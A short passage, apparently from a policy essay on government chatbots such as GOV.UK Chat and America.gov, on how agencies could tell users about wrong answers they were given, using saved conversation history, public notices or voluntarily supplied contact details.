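GOV.UK Chat could perhaps also add a correction to a saved conversation without any official learning whose it was. The app can show people their own past conversations, so it presumably has some way of finding them again. At present, such corrections would be possible for only 90 days. America.gov keeps no chat history, so it would have to rely on public notices to reach people it had misinformed.

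Some users will still refuse to leave their contact details. The agency should respect that choice, but before they decide, the chatbot needs to explain that nobody will be able to tell them if the answer turns out to be wrong.
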